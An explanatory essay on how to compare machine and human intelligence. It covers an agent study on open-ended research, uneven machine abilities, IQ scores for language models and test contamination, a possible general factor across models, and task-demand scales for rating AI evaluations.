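Research involves more than solving problems that someone else has clearly stated. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

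Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and scientists who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. Still, these systems belong to a generation of models that does extremely well on exams, and their failures here are what we would expect if producing results and judging which ones are worth having are separate skills. The study shows that an exam score can be a poor guide to the work the exam is supposed to represent, but it gives no reason to think machines can't learn to judge results.

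Scott Alexander suggested a related reason why machines seem to spend so long in the human range, which is that they can be better than people at some parts of a task and worse at others. A self-driving car may react faster than any person and never get lost, yet handle ice or a stray animal badly, so its average falls among human drivers although it doesn't resemble any of them. For years after Deep Blue's victory, people could still play some parts of chess better than programs, and a person working with a program could beat either alone.

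Alexander found it odd that such averages so often fall within the human range. One of his readers gave the good answer that people only hold contests that either side might win. The comparison therefore leaves out tasks that machines have always done far better than people, such as long division, and tasks that machines can't yet attempt.

Because ability is so uneven, a record in one domain doesn't show how intelligent a machine is in general. Stockfish can't read a sentence. Its success proves that the best human chess isn't the best possible chess, and the same is probably true of other skills. People didn't evolve to play chess, however, so they may be unusually far from the limit in it. Language models are better evidence about general ability, because a single model can write, translate, program and prove theorems. But models are easiest to train where a computer can check the answers,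 as in mathematics and programming, and their most impressive scores are in those same domains.

### Giving a language model an IQ

Some people have given IQ tests to language models because an IQ seems to offer a simple comparison across domains. In April 2025, journalist Maxim Lott's website Tracking AI reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 136 on a Mensa Norway puzzle test. The model scored 116 on another set of puzzles that their author had kept off the internet. About 1 person in 120 scores 136 or above, compared with about 1 in 7 who score 116 or above.

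One likely reason for the difference is that the Mensa test is public. Developers train language models on text from the internet, which can include the puzzles, their answers and discussions of how to solve them. A person who had memorised the answers would also score highly, and a psychologist would discard the result. The two tests might also differ in difficulty, so memorisation may not explain the whole 20-point gap.

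Secret questions wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a language model has no age group to be compared with. We could compare it with 30-year-olds and learn how many of them it outscored on that test, but we wouldn't learn much about its other abilities.

We can infer something about a person's other abilities from a short test because of *g*, but psychologists found *g* in people, and machines need not have it. For example, a language model can repeat a thousand digits it has just read. That would be astonishing in a person, but it isn't evidence of unusual reasoning ability in the model.

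Language models might have a general factor of their own. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) compared 591 language models on 12 tests and found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. But a model with more training data and computing power should improve at most things at once, which could produce this pattern without any resemblance to human *g*. Developers also often make one model by modifying another, so the 591 models are less independent than 591 unrelated people would be. Even if models have a general factor, psychologists would have to work out again which tests measure it best, because the tests that work well for people might work badly for machines.

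### Rating the task instead of the test-taker

Another approach is to rate how demanding each task is and then find the most demanding tasks that a person or machine can do. Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote a scale describing each of 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, attention, and knowledge of various subjects. The scales run from level 0, for no demand, to level 5 and above. They then had GPT-4o, a language model, rate about 16,000 questions from 20 existing AI tests on these scales.

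The researchers gave the questions to 15 language models and plotted how each model's success rate fell as the demands rose. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. If a model answers 90% of logical reasoning questions correctly at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4, its logical reasoning ability is 3. Rasch defined ability in much the same way, but he had to work out difficulty from people's answers. Zhou and colleagues get difficulty from the content of the question, so they don't need a norming sample.

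In the resulting profiles, newer models usually did better than older ones, but not on every scale. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step gained most in logic, abstraction and working out what people are thinking. The method also exposed faults in the tests. One that was supposed to measure logical reasoning also required a lot of specialist knowledge. Another contained only questions of middling difficulty, so it couldn't distinguish among the weakest models or among the strongest.

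Profiles like these are useful if they predict how a model will do on new questions. Zhou and colleagues could predict, about 88% of the time, whether GPT-4o and another leading model would answer a question correctly, including on unfamiliar tasks. We can't tell from an IQ of 136 which questions a model will fail.

People could answer the same questions and get profiles on the same scales, which would allow a comparison with machines that doesn't depend on rank. The units are still open to dispute, because the steps between levels depend on how the researchers worded them and how GPT-4o applied that wording. Because the highest category is "5 and above", the scales can show that a machine has passed the most demanding questions written for it, but to place it any higher, someone would have to write harder questions and know the answers.
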